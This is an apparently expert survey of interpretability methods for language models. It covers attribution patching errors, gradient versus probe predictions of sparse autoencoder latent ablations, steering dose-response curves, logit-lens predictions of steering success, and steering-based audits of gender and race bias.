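Attribution patching fails with one common output score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after a patch. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum in the unpatched model. Its gradient there is zero for every component, however important.

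### Components that the gradient misses

Patching the components with the largest estimated effects reveals overestimates, but not estimates that are wrongly close to zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore concentrated on components that attribution patching misses. Patching every component to find them is rarely possible. By their count, a 70-billion-parameter model processing a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations.

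They traced many of the missed components to saturated attention, where the softmax function is almost flat. Suppose one position's score exceeds its only competitor's by 6, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. The slope there is 0.0025. If patching the key lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.02. If the output changes by 3 per unit of weight, the true effect is about −2.6 and the estimate is −0.06. Saturation differs from attention self-repair, where the true effect of patching a single score is small.

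The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only for later layers. In the example, this gives the correct −2.6. For all the queries and keys in a model, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

Other components had small estimates because two effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient slightly overstates the indirect effect as −1.0, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.0. In a model with 24 layers, averaging the absolute estimates and rescaling gives a score of about 0.04.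 This is still inaccurate, but it moves the component up from the bottom of the ranking.

The explanation fits some cases better than others. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose rank improved greatly with GradDrop. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

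AtP*, which combines both remedies, did better than plain attribution patching in tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Even plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, including patching components in groups. It was only somewhat less effective with two unrelated passages of text than with carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompts, because exact cancellation on one prompt seldom recurs on another.

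These tests measured only the ranking, not how close the estimates were to the true effects. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work best for small components such as neurons and attention heads. They advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where the change is larger and the response may be less linear.

Researchers can also estimate what a gradient-based ranking of components has missed. They patch random groups of low-ranked components and, for each component, compare the results from groups that include it with the results from groups that don't. The difference estimates that component's effect, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden. The method assumes that the effects in a group roughly add up, so it may miss components that matter only in combination.

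### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients is another way to handle flat regions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines it with attribution patching for connections. The resulting method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several blends of the two prompts, usually five, instead of using only the gradient at the original prompt. Most of these blends lie away from the minimum of the KL divergence, so the method also works with that score.

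*MIB* (2025), the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues tested their modified gradients, compares such methods by the circuits they produce. It keeps a share s of the model's connections, starting with the highest-ranked, and replaces the rest with activations from the altered prompt. F is the share of the model's performance that survives. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) writes the benchmark's two scores as sums over ten circuit sizes:

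CPR = Σ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) · (Fⱼ + Fⱼ₊₁) / 2

CMD = Σ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) · (|1 − Fⱼ| + |1 − Fⱼ₊₁|) / 2

CPR is the area under the performance curve (higher is better). CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the whole model's (lower is better). EAP-IG had a higher CPR than ordinary attribution patching on all 11 combinations of model and task in *MIB*. The mean CPR of ordinary attribution patching was 0.93 when the replacement activations came from the altered prompt, but 0.47 when they were average activations.

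A high CPR can be misleading because F can exceed 1. EAP-IG's best result, 3.20, means that its circuits performed the task far more strongly than the whole model, perhaps because they left out components that work against the answer. In a comparison over 12 combinations in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a method that learns its ranking from interventions had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, mostly because its circuits overshot the whole model's performance. But the paper's own method had a much higher total for 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations, 9.1 compared with 1.0.

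The same comparison also ranked components by their exact patching effects. The paper's method, which takes interactions into account, beat this ranking too on one summary of the performance curve. So even knowing the exact effect of patching each component would not always identify the best circuit, and a method can find a better circuit without predicting individual effects more accurately.

### The size of the errors in newer models

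*When Attribution Patching Lies* compared gradient estimates with exact patching effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important attention heads, the average error before any curvature correction was 15 to 22 percent of the range of true effects on the names task, 7 to 44 percent on the year-range task, and 42 to 69 percent on the factual task. Part of this difference may come from the kind of change rather than the kind of knowledge, because the names task swaps one plausible name for another, whereas the factual task inserts a random token.

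Attribution patching again ranked heads well despite large errors in Gemma-2-2B. Its error on factual statements was 52 percent, but the rank correlation over all heads (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.72, the highest the paper reports. The lowest was 0.35, for Pythia-410M. In GPT-2, attribution patching identified 95 percent of the 20 heads with the largest effects on the names task.

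The errors also have a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in GPT-2, and that the estimates for many components were wrong in the same direction across prompts. They measured some of these errors exactly on one set of prompts and used them to correct the estimates of average effects on another. This cut the error on factual statements by 75 to 79 percent in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but raised the error on the names task by 52 percent in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured components mainly where the estimates were large, and the errors there probably didn't represent those on other prompts.

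Gradients can fail more broadly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching and exact patching were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.09). Attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the true effect was negative. Its estimates for other kinds of change were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. The study patched layers rather than single heads, so the result fits the warning from Kramár and colleagues about large components, although the different model type may also be responsible.

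### What activations alone leave open

Researchers usually select sparse autoencoder latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then ablate or steer them to try to change that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether these correlations predict the effects of interventions, and whether gradients predict them better.

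They begin by defining the quantity to estimate, which they call the intervention attribution:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Attribution patching estimates how an edit to one layer's activations changes the log-probability of the correct answer on a single prompt. It takes the dot product of the edit and the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activations. Averaging this estimate over prompts gives a latent's attribution for that edit. Steering adds the same multiple of the latent's direction on every prompt. Ablation removes whatever the latent contributes on each prompt, so the edit is large where the latent is strongly active and zero where it is inactive. A latent therefore has a different attribution for each edit.

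Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs alone generally can't determine this quantity, or even its sign. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the outputs 0 and 1. The function F = x₁ + t·x₂ fits these observations for any number t. A unit step along (0, 1) changes the output by t, which can be positive, negative or zero. Every correlation, difference in means or probe coefficient computed from these two prompts is the same for all values of t.

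The general proof covers any edit whose average lies at least partly outside the directions in which activations vary across prompts. It assumes that adding a linear function to a possible model gives another possible model. A trained network is one particular function, and a backward pass gives its slope in any direction. The proof shows only that one can't work out that slope from activations and outputs alone.

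Guo and colleagues report that, in the median case, more than 99.9 percent of the length of a steering edit lay outside the observed variation. But they measured this within groups of at most 11 prompts, in spaces with at least 768 dimensions. Eleven points can vary in at most 10 directions, so almost any edit would give a similar figure. With thousands of varied prompts, the observed directions might cover much more of the space. The proof therefore applies to their experiment but may not rule out learning from larger collections.

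### Why a probe and a gradient disagree

To compare correlation with gradients on the same scale, Guo and colleagues turn a correlation into a prediction. They define a latent's score as how far the activation at the prompt's last token extends along the latent's direction. They fit a straight line to the output against this score, then multiply the line's slope by the average change that an edit makes to the score. The result is the probe's prediction, ρ, and its gap from the gradient's prediction is exactly

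ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual, s, arises when the slope of the line through different prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt.
- The omitted-variable term, c, arises because other parts of the activation change along with the score across prompts, whereas the edit moves only the latent's direction. It also covers edits at positions that the probe doesn't read.
- The edit–gradient covariance, e, arises when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive. It is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt.

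Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The table adds the actual effect of the edit.

| Output and observed activations | Edit | Source of the gap | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³, with x = −1 or 1 | Add 1 | s | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₂, with x₁ and x₂ always equal | Add 1 to x₁ | c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x²/4, with x = 0 or 2 | Set x to 0 | e | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

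In the example with x₁ and x₂, the probe attributes x₂'s effect to x₁, which is the same error that occurs when a companion concept confounds a CAV. In the last example, the probe predicts the effect of ablation exactly, while the gradient predicts twice that effect. The formula gives the probe's distance from the first-order effect, which can differ from its distance from the actual effect, so only real interventions can show whether the probe or the gradient predicts better.

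### Tests on single latents

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. The 11 tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, completing names and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Their main selection method, FDFI, ranks latents by their statistical importance for the output while accounting for correlations among the latents. They computed the probe's slopes only among prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a slope fitted to a whole task mostly reflects differences between answers and lengths.

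They then ablated one latent at a time at every position except the first and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with both predictions. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of that log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with true effect, gradient | Correlation with true effect, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
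|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient's predictions were better on every measure. They were excellent in GPT-2 and Llama, but in the two Gemma models they explained only about a third of the variance in the true effects, which is not much more than Syed and colleagues found in 2023. In these models, it is therefore much easier to predict whether removing a latent will lower the answer's probability than to predict by how much.

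The probe's sign results look worse than guessing mainly because Guo and colleagues leave out ablations with no effect and count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there, even if the latent is active earlier in the prompt. Where the probe reads explains only part of its weakness. Probes that read the average over all positions almost never predicted no change for this reason, but they still disagreed in sign with the average gradient prediction for 16 to 54 percent of latents, depending on the model and the type of average. They also overstated the size of that prediction several times over.

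### Small and large steering steps

In the steering tests, the gradient's accuracy depended on the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues steered the latents with the largest probe coefficients in both directions by a quarter of the score's standard deviation. The gradient gave the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task, and the median ratio of the true response to the prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001. The probe's coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

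This is close to checking a derivative against its own definition. The steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. They confirm that the probe predicts the local response badly, but they provide little evidence about interventions large enough to change what a model writes.

Larger steps are more informative. Guo and colleagues scaled them to the highest activation that each latent reached on the evaluation prompts:

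| Size of step | Latents selected by FDFI: gradient off by more than half | Latents selected by probe coefficient: gradient off by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum activation | 4–24% | 7–15% |
| Five maximum activations | 65–74% | 39–60% |

At one maximum activation, the gradient still gave the right sign for 93 to 98 percent of the latents. Even at five maximum activations, the gradient's prediction was closer to the true response than the probe's in at least 95 percent of cases.

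Passing this test is also easier than predicting the effect of a single intervention. The test subtracts the output after a negative step from the output after a positive one and divides by the distance between them, so any curvature that affects both steps equally cancels. For the function 3c − c² at c = 2, the result equals the slope, −1, for a step of any size. The gradient therefore passes the two-sided test even though it predicts the wrong sign for the effect of removing the concept. The single-latent ablations are better evidence because they don't have this weakness.

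### Choosing which latents to ablate

One prompt shows how a statistical ranking can mislead. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first, of the 39 it selected for the task, raised this probability to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations in the log-probability for the two ablations, and the true changes were 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that accepted only cases where selection by gradient had done better, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

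Among the latents selected by FDFI, the gradient predicted which one had the strongest steering response per unit of step more accurately for small steps than for large ones. The latent ranked first by gradient was the correct one in all 28 combinations of model and task when the step was one standard deviation. It was correct in 16 when the step was one maximum activation, and in only 5 when the step was five times the maximum activation, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

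Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28. However, FDFI's sets had larger average effects in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between the two methods could have come from the choice of tasks.

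This comparison favours the gradient method, which chooses sets that maximise the total predicted effect and so tends to combine latents that push the answer in the same direction. The correlation and coefficient methods rank latents by absolute value, so a set can mix latents that raise the answer's probability with latents that lower it, and removing them together partly cancels their effects. Choosing latents with the same sign for every method would have made the comparison fairer.

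### From single latents to concepts

The joint ablations also produced the clearest failure of the gradient. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents, one chosen by FDFI and one by gradient. The gradient's summed predictions were increases of 0.176 and 0.316 standard deviations in the log-probability of "Italian", but the ablations lowered it by 0.142 and 0.066. For a single latent from the gradient set, however, the predicted change on the same prompt was 0.019 and the true change was 0.017.

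Failures like this matter for concepts because a sparse autoencoder can divide a concept among several latents, and one latent can combine parts of several concepts. Guo and colleagues selected latents by their statistics and didn't require any of them to have a meaning people could name. Their ablations also keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, including any information it contains about the concept.

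Gradients can correctly predict the sign of the effect of removing each latent and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing the whole concept. Suppose that three latents each contribute 1 to a concept's total strength c, and that the output is 1 − exp(−3c). At c = 3, the gradient predicts that removing one latent will lower the output by 0.0004, and it actually falls by 0.0024. But removing all three latents lowers the output by almost 1, about 900 times the sum of the three predictions.

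Guo and colleagues studied why gradient-based predictions for sets of latents go wrong. When they ablated the latents together but only partially, the error shrank roughly with the square of the ablation's strength in all four models, as Taylor's theorem implies. At full strength, interactions between latents accounted for more than half of the error only in Gemma-2-9B. In the other three models, most of the error came from the nonlinear response to each latent alone, so measuring the effect of ablating each latent separately and adding up the results would remove much of it. To measure the effect of the concept, a researcher would still have to establish which latents represent it and then ablate them together. The joint ablation takes one extra run per prompt, however many latents there are.

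## Do gradients predict the effects of steering?

With steering, the researcher chooses how much to change the activations, whereas the size of an ablation or a patch depends on the activations themselves. The researcher can therefore steer in the same direction at many strengths to see where the gradient's predictions are no longer accurate.

### The dose-response curve

Steering moves an activation a along a direction v, and the strength t is the distance it moves. Plotting the change in the output against t gives a dose-response curve:

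D(t) = F(a + tv) − F(a)

The slope of this curve at t = 0 is the directional derivative. Predicting the effect of steering from a gradient means extending that slope in a straight line. The first three curves in the table start with the same slope, so the prediction is the same for all three.

| Curve | Effect at strength t | Initial slope | Forecast at t = 4 | True effect at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
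| Straight | 0.5t | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattening | 1 − exp(−0.5t) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Reversing | 0.5t − 0.2t² | 0.5 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Delayed | 1/(1 + exp(6 − 2t)) − 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The probability in the delayed curve starts at 0.0025. Its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rise by exactly 2 per unit of strength, so a gradient of the log-odds would have predicted their change perfectly. Generated text can hide an effect in the same way. Suppose a model always writes the most likely token, and that token's logit is 3 higher than the next highest. If steering closes the gap by 1 per unit of strength, the text stays the same until the strength t reaches 3. Text that doesn't change under weak steering is therefore poor evidence that the slope is zero. The logits can also be flat near the starting point, for example where attention is saturated.

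These differences between curves only appear with larger steps. In steering tests by Guo, Li and Chen, the gradient predicted the effects of small steps almost exactly, but not those of large ones.

### Predicting relative strength from geometry

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that a linear formula can predict how strongly different directions steer. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each concept they computed 14 directions, ranging from one that resembles a linear classifier's weights to the difference in means. A penalty λ sets each direction's place in this range, much as it does for CAVs from ridge regression.

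Comparing directions fairly requires a common dose. Activations in the layers they steered are about 10 units long in Llama and about 40,000 in Gemma, so the same distance can be a large step in one model and a tiny one in another. Sadeghi and Becker instead steered along each direction until it caused a fixed side effect, measured as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated sentences with and without steering. They then compared each direction's effect with that of the mean difference. Their formula for this ratio is

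relative effect ≈ (strength for w / strength for the mean difference) × cos θ

where both strengths produce the same side effect and θ is the angle between the direction w and the mean difference. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 that can go 1.4 times as far should have 0.42 times the effect.

The table compares predicted and measured ratios for two of the directions. The unit τ is the average within-group variance per dimension. The directions near λ = τ were the best probes.

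| Concept and model | λ = τ, predicted | λ = τ, measured | λ = 100τ, predicted | λ = 100τ, measured | Correlation over 14 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
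| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 make the formula look more accurate than it is. Because the 14 directions form a smooth sequence, any formula that captures the general rise and fall of the effect will correlate well with it. For truthfulness in Gemma, the correlation is 0.91 even though both predicted ratios in the table are little more than half the measured ones.

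The formula also doesn't use a gradient. Write g for the gradient, u for the mean difference scaled to length one, and n for the unit vector perpendicular to u that completes w. The directional derivative along w is then

g · w = cos θ (g · u) + sin θ (g · n)

Sadeghi and Becker assume that the second term is zero, i.e. that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. A wrong prediction can come from a curved response or from a gradient with a component along n. They favour the gradient explanation for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where some directions steered better than predicted. A backward pass could test this by computing g · n.

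Some indirect evidence suggests that the curves are fairly straight at these doses. The researchers compared directions at side effects from a quarter to four times the original level. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, this corresponds to about a fourfold range of strengths. For truthfulness, across this range, the direction at λ = τ had 13 to 27 percent of the mean difference's effect in Llama and Qwen, and 61 to 72 percent in Gemma. Straight curves would keep these ratios constant, but so would curves that bend in the same way.

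These results give another reason to prefer mean differences to classifier weights when choosing a concept direction. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 percent. But when the researchers used the same text for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

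### Reading the answer before the last layer

Another way to predict the effect of steering is to check whether you can already decode the answer from an earlier layer using the model's output weights. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and the output weights directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the logit lens's top token was the correct answer, and compared this accuracy with the effect of steering.

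Billa tested steering on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. For each concept, the steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with the target answer minus the mean on prompts with the other answer. Billa added this vector to the activations on prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. Across concepts, the highest logit lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect at any layer. In Llama-8B, for example, the logit lens accuracy for continents reached 0.70, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.77.

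Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The correlation also depended on the tasks being closely matched. Across five families of prompts that varied more, such as arithmetic and geography, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

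This is not a test of the gradient either, because logit lens accuracy describes where the answer is readable without the later layers, and the steering effect is the largest change in probability from a full-sized push. Billa's closest equivalent to a derivative was the steering vector multiplied by the output weights, which estimates the vector's direct effect on the target's logit. This estimate correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. A gradient through the whole network would also include what the later layers do with the vector, so it might predict the steering effect better, but Billa did not compare the two.

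The method identifies layers where a concept is easy to decode but hard to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified concepts with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers did not change the target's probability. When Billa tried to redirect prompts about London towards Paris, steering at the middle layer had no effect, but steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

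These findings concern single-token answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment at layers less than halfway through the models, and Billa also found that a refusal direction worked at a middle layer. Since Billa's main measure is a probability, a failed steering attempt may also have moved the target token's logit without making the token likely.

One exception to the pattern needs a better explanation. For a gender concept, the logit lens accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the target's initial probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But the probability could still have risen by 0.6, and the slope of a probability with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.25. Any appreciable increase in the log-odds should therefore have noticeably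 raised the probability.

Billa also measured how strongly the logits responded to small steps in random directions. Steering worked less well in layers where this response was stronger, with a pooled rank correlation of −0.71. Random steps reveal almost nothing about the slope along a particular concept, so this result doesn't show that a large directional derivative predicts weak steering. Depth may explain the correlation, since steering worked best in late layers, where few layers remain to amplify a random step.

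### The same vector on different inputs

Steering that works on average can fail or backfire on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets on behaviours such as preferring a smaller immediate reward. The output score is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Braun averages this score over all test prompts at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fits a straight line to the averages, and uses its slope as the behaviour's steerability score. Braun separately counts the prompts on which steering lowers the output score.

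The second measure is necessary because the average can hide these prompts. Apart from prompts where steering has no effect, the share of prompts on which steering works is a TCAV score computed from finite steps instead of gradients.

A steering effect can reverse between prompts even if no single prompt's dose-response curve reverses. For example, when "not" reverses the effect of "good" in a review, the curve for each prompt can be straight and its gradient correct, but the average describes neither prompt. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along that vector. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. Computing a gradient for each prompt would show how many of the reversals the slope predicts.

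Prompts can also differ in how close the model is to changing its answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying they didn't know the answers to factual questions. Among wrong answers the model rarely repeated when asked again, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Among wrong answers it repeated consistently, abstentions rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. The vector may have had a similar effect on the logits in both groups, but the consistent answers had a larger lead over abstaining.

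In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined changes to all the logits at once. When they removed the same latent on many prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the logits rarely changed in the same direction each time. Latents associated with facts, such as a city's country, often had effects confined to a few directions, whereas the effects of latents involved in copying or applying a rule were mostly scattered.

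These were ablations rather than steering, but the effects vary for the same reason. A latent always writes along the same direction in its own layer, but the later layers respond to it differently on each prompt. A latent with scattered effects may still be reliable. For example, a latent that helps copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and of "chair" on another. The direction of the logit change then varies, but the derivative of the correct answer's logit could be positive every time.

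Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the gradient to explain why steering effects vary. For a small step of size α along a latent's direction d, the change in the logits is approximately αJd, where J is the matrix of all the logits' derivatives. The effect is consistent if Jd points the same way on different prompts. Duan predicted consistency and side effects without computing J, using simpler statistics such as how closely a latent's direction resembles others and which latents are active together. These statistics were better predictors than a latent's frequency or strength alone in four models, though the advantage was small in Gemma-2-2B. Latents selected using the predictions steered more consistently in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the only improvement was fewer side effects.

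### Latents that detect a concept but don't produce it

Researchers often choose a latent for steering by looking at the text that activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows why this can fail. It distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model produce them.

The input score and the output score both use the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates most strongly with a latent's direction. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how likely the best-ranked token from the list becomes under strong steering with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In late layers the pattern was reversed, and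 few latents scored highly on both.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent's causal effect was on the words that follow "primary" rather than on "primary" itself. The gradient of the logit for "primary" would therefore probably be small, while the gradient for "school" might be large. A gradient test depends on choosing the right output to differentiate, and a latent's label may suggest the wrong one.

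Steering with a latent in layer 22 did produce its concept, hair. At low strength the text was unchanged, at medium strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and at high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. If success means coherent text about hair, the dose-response curve is flat, then rises, then falls. The slope of the "hair" logit at zero steering strength can't show at what strength the text will become incoherent.

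Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a public benchmark. With the strictest filter, the benchmark scores at two layers of Gemma-2-9B were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's original results. But their own unfiltered run scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering alone improved the scores by 86 and 21 percent. They also compute the output score by steering strongly on one prompt, so it measures a finite effect rather than predicting one from the unsteered model. A gradient could screen all the latents in a layer with one backward pass per output token, but it would miss those whose effects appear only at high strength.

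### What selection by gradient gains and costs

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing latents, by correlation and by gradient. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, such as science or fantasy. For each concept value, they first selected the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label. They then set that latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept.

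One gradient-based method for selecting latents starts a backward pass from a probe for the concept, multiplies each latent's gradient by its activation, and chooses the latent with the largest average product. Steering with latents chosen this way generally changed the target concept much more, but was slightly less selective.

Selectivity here is the size of the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all other concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 for latents chosen by correlation, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. These averages look low partly because the denominator sums many effects. For positive sentiment, there are eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.5 means the average side effect was a quarter as large as the intended one.

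Selectivity falls because the selection rule is based only on the size of a latent's effect on the target. Suppose one latent changes the target by 10 and other concepts by a total of 15, while another changes the target by 4 and other concepts by a total of 4. The rule picks the first, although the second is more selective. A backward pass for each of the other concepts would reveal this difference before any steering, at least for small steps.

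Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents together. The joint effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or higher. The side effects therefore came from individual latents rather than from interactions between them. But additive effects can still be nonlinear. If the output is √c + √d, the effects of c and d add up exactly, but both dose-response curves flatten.

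### Auditing a model over a range of strengths

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to test whether language models make decisions that depend on gender or race. They define sensitivity as TCAV's directional derivative, but they measure the effects of finite amounts of steering. For example, they remove explicit mentions of gender from a loan application and steer the model at 11 strengths from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). They fit a straight line to the outputs and use its slope as the sensitivity score.

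A fitted slope can detect effects that the derivative at zero misses. For example, if the output is 0 up to a strength of 0.4 and 1 from 0.6 upwards, the derivative at zero is 0 but the fitted slope is 0.55. Both are 0 if the output rises equally in both directions, as strength² does, so a model that responds strongly to gender would still pass the test. Plotting the 11 outputs would reveal the response.

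Before each push, the method removes the activation's component along the gender direction, so every input starts from a neutral point. Cyberey and colleagues state that this changes only the line's height, not its slope. This is true if the response is linear, but if it is curved, the slope at the neutral point can differ from the slope at the original activation.

They compared steering with two changes to the text of 1,000 loan applications: stating the applicant's gender and adding a first name. The table shows the results in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women. The steering results are changes per unit of steering strength.

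| Model | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Stated gender | Names almost exclusive to one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 | −3.66 | −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

In Llama, stating the gender suggested little bias, while steering and names suggested substantial bias. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, steering and names suggested bias in the same direction, but stating the gender suggested the opposite direction. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering can uncover risks that simple edits to the text miss.

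The name test supports this, but less strongly than it appears to in the table. When the researchers included all names whose bearers are at least 90 percent one gender, Llama's difference fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points. The gender signal in these names should be almost as strong, so the most extreme names may differ in something else, such as the ethnic background they suggest. The size of the steering score also depends on the length of the vector, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

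The disagreement was larger in a task where models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a short transcript. For Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards a vector for Black racial identity raised the conviction rate by about 20 points per unit of strength. A second vector, from different data and a different layer, raised it by less than 5 points. Changing the dialect of the transcript raised the rate by 3 points, but stating that the speaker was Black lowered it by 15. Cyberey and colleagues see the conflict between the two text edits as a sign that such tests are unreliable. However, a model may respond differently to dialect and to an explicit mention of race, in which case both results are correct. The two steering vectors agreed on the sign in nearly every comparison, but similar vectors would agree even if both included something besides race.

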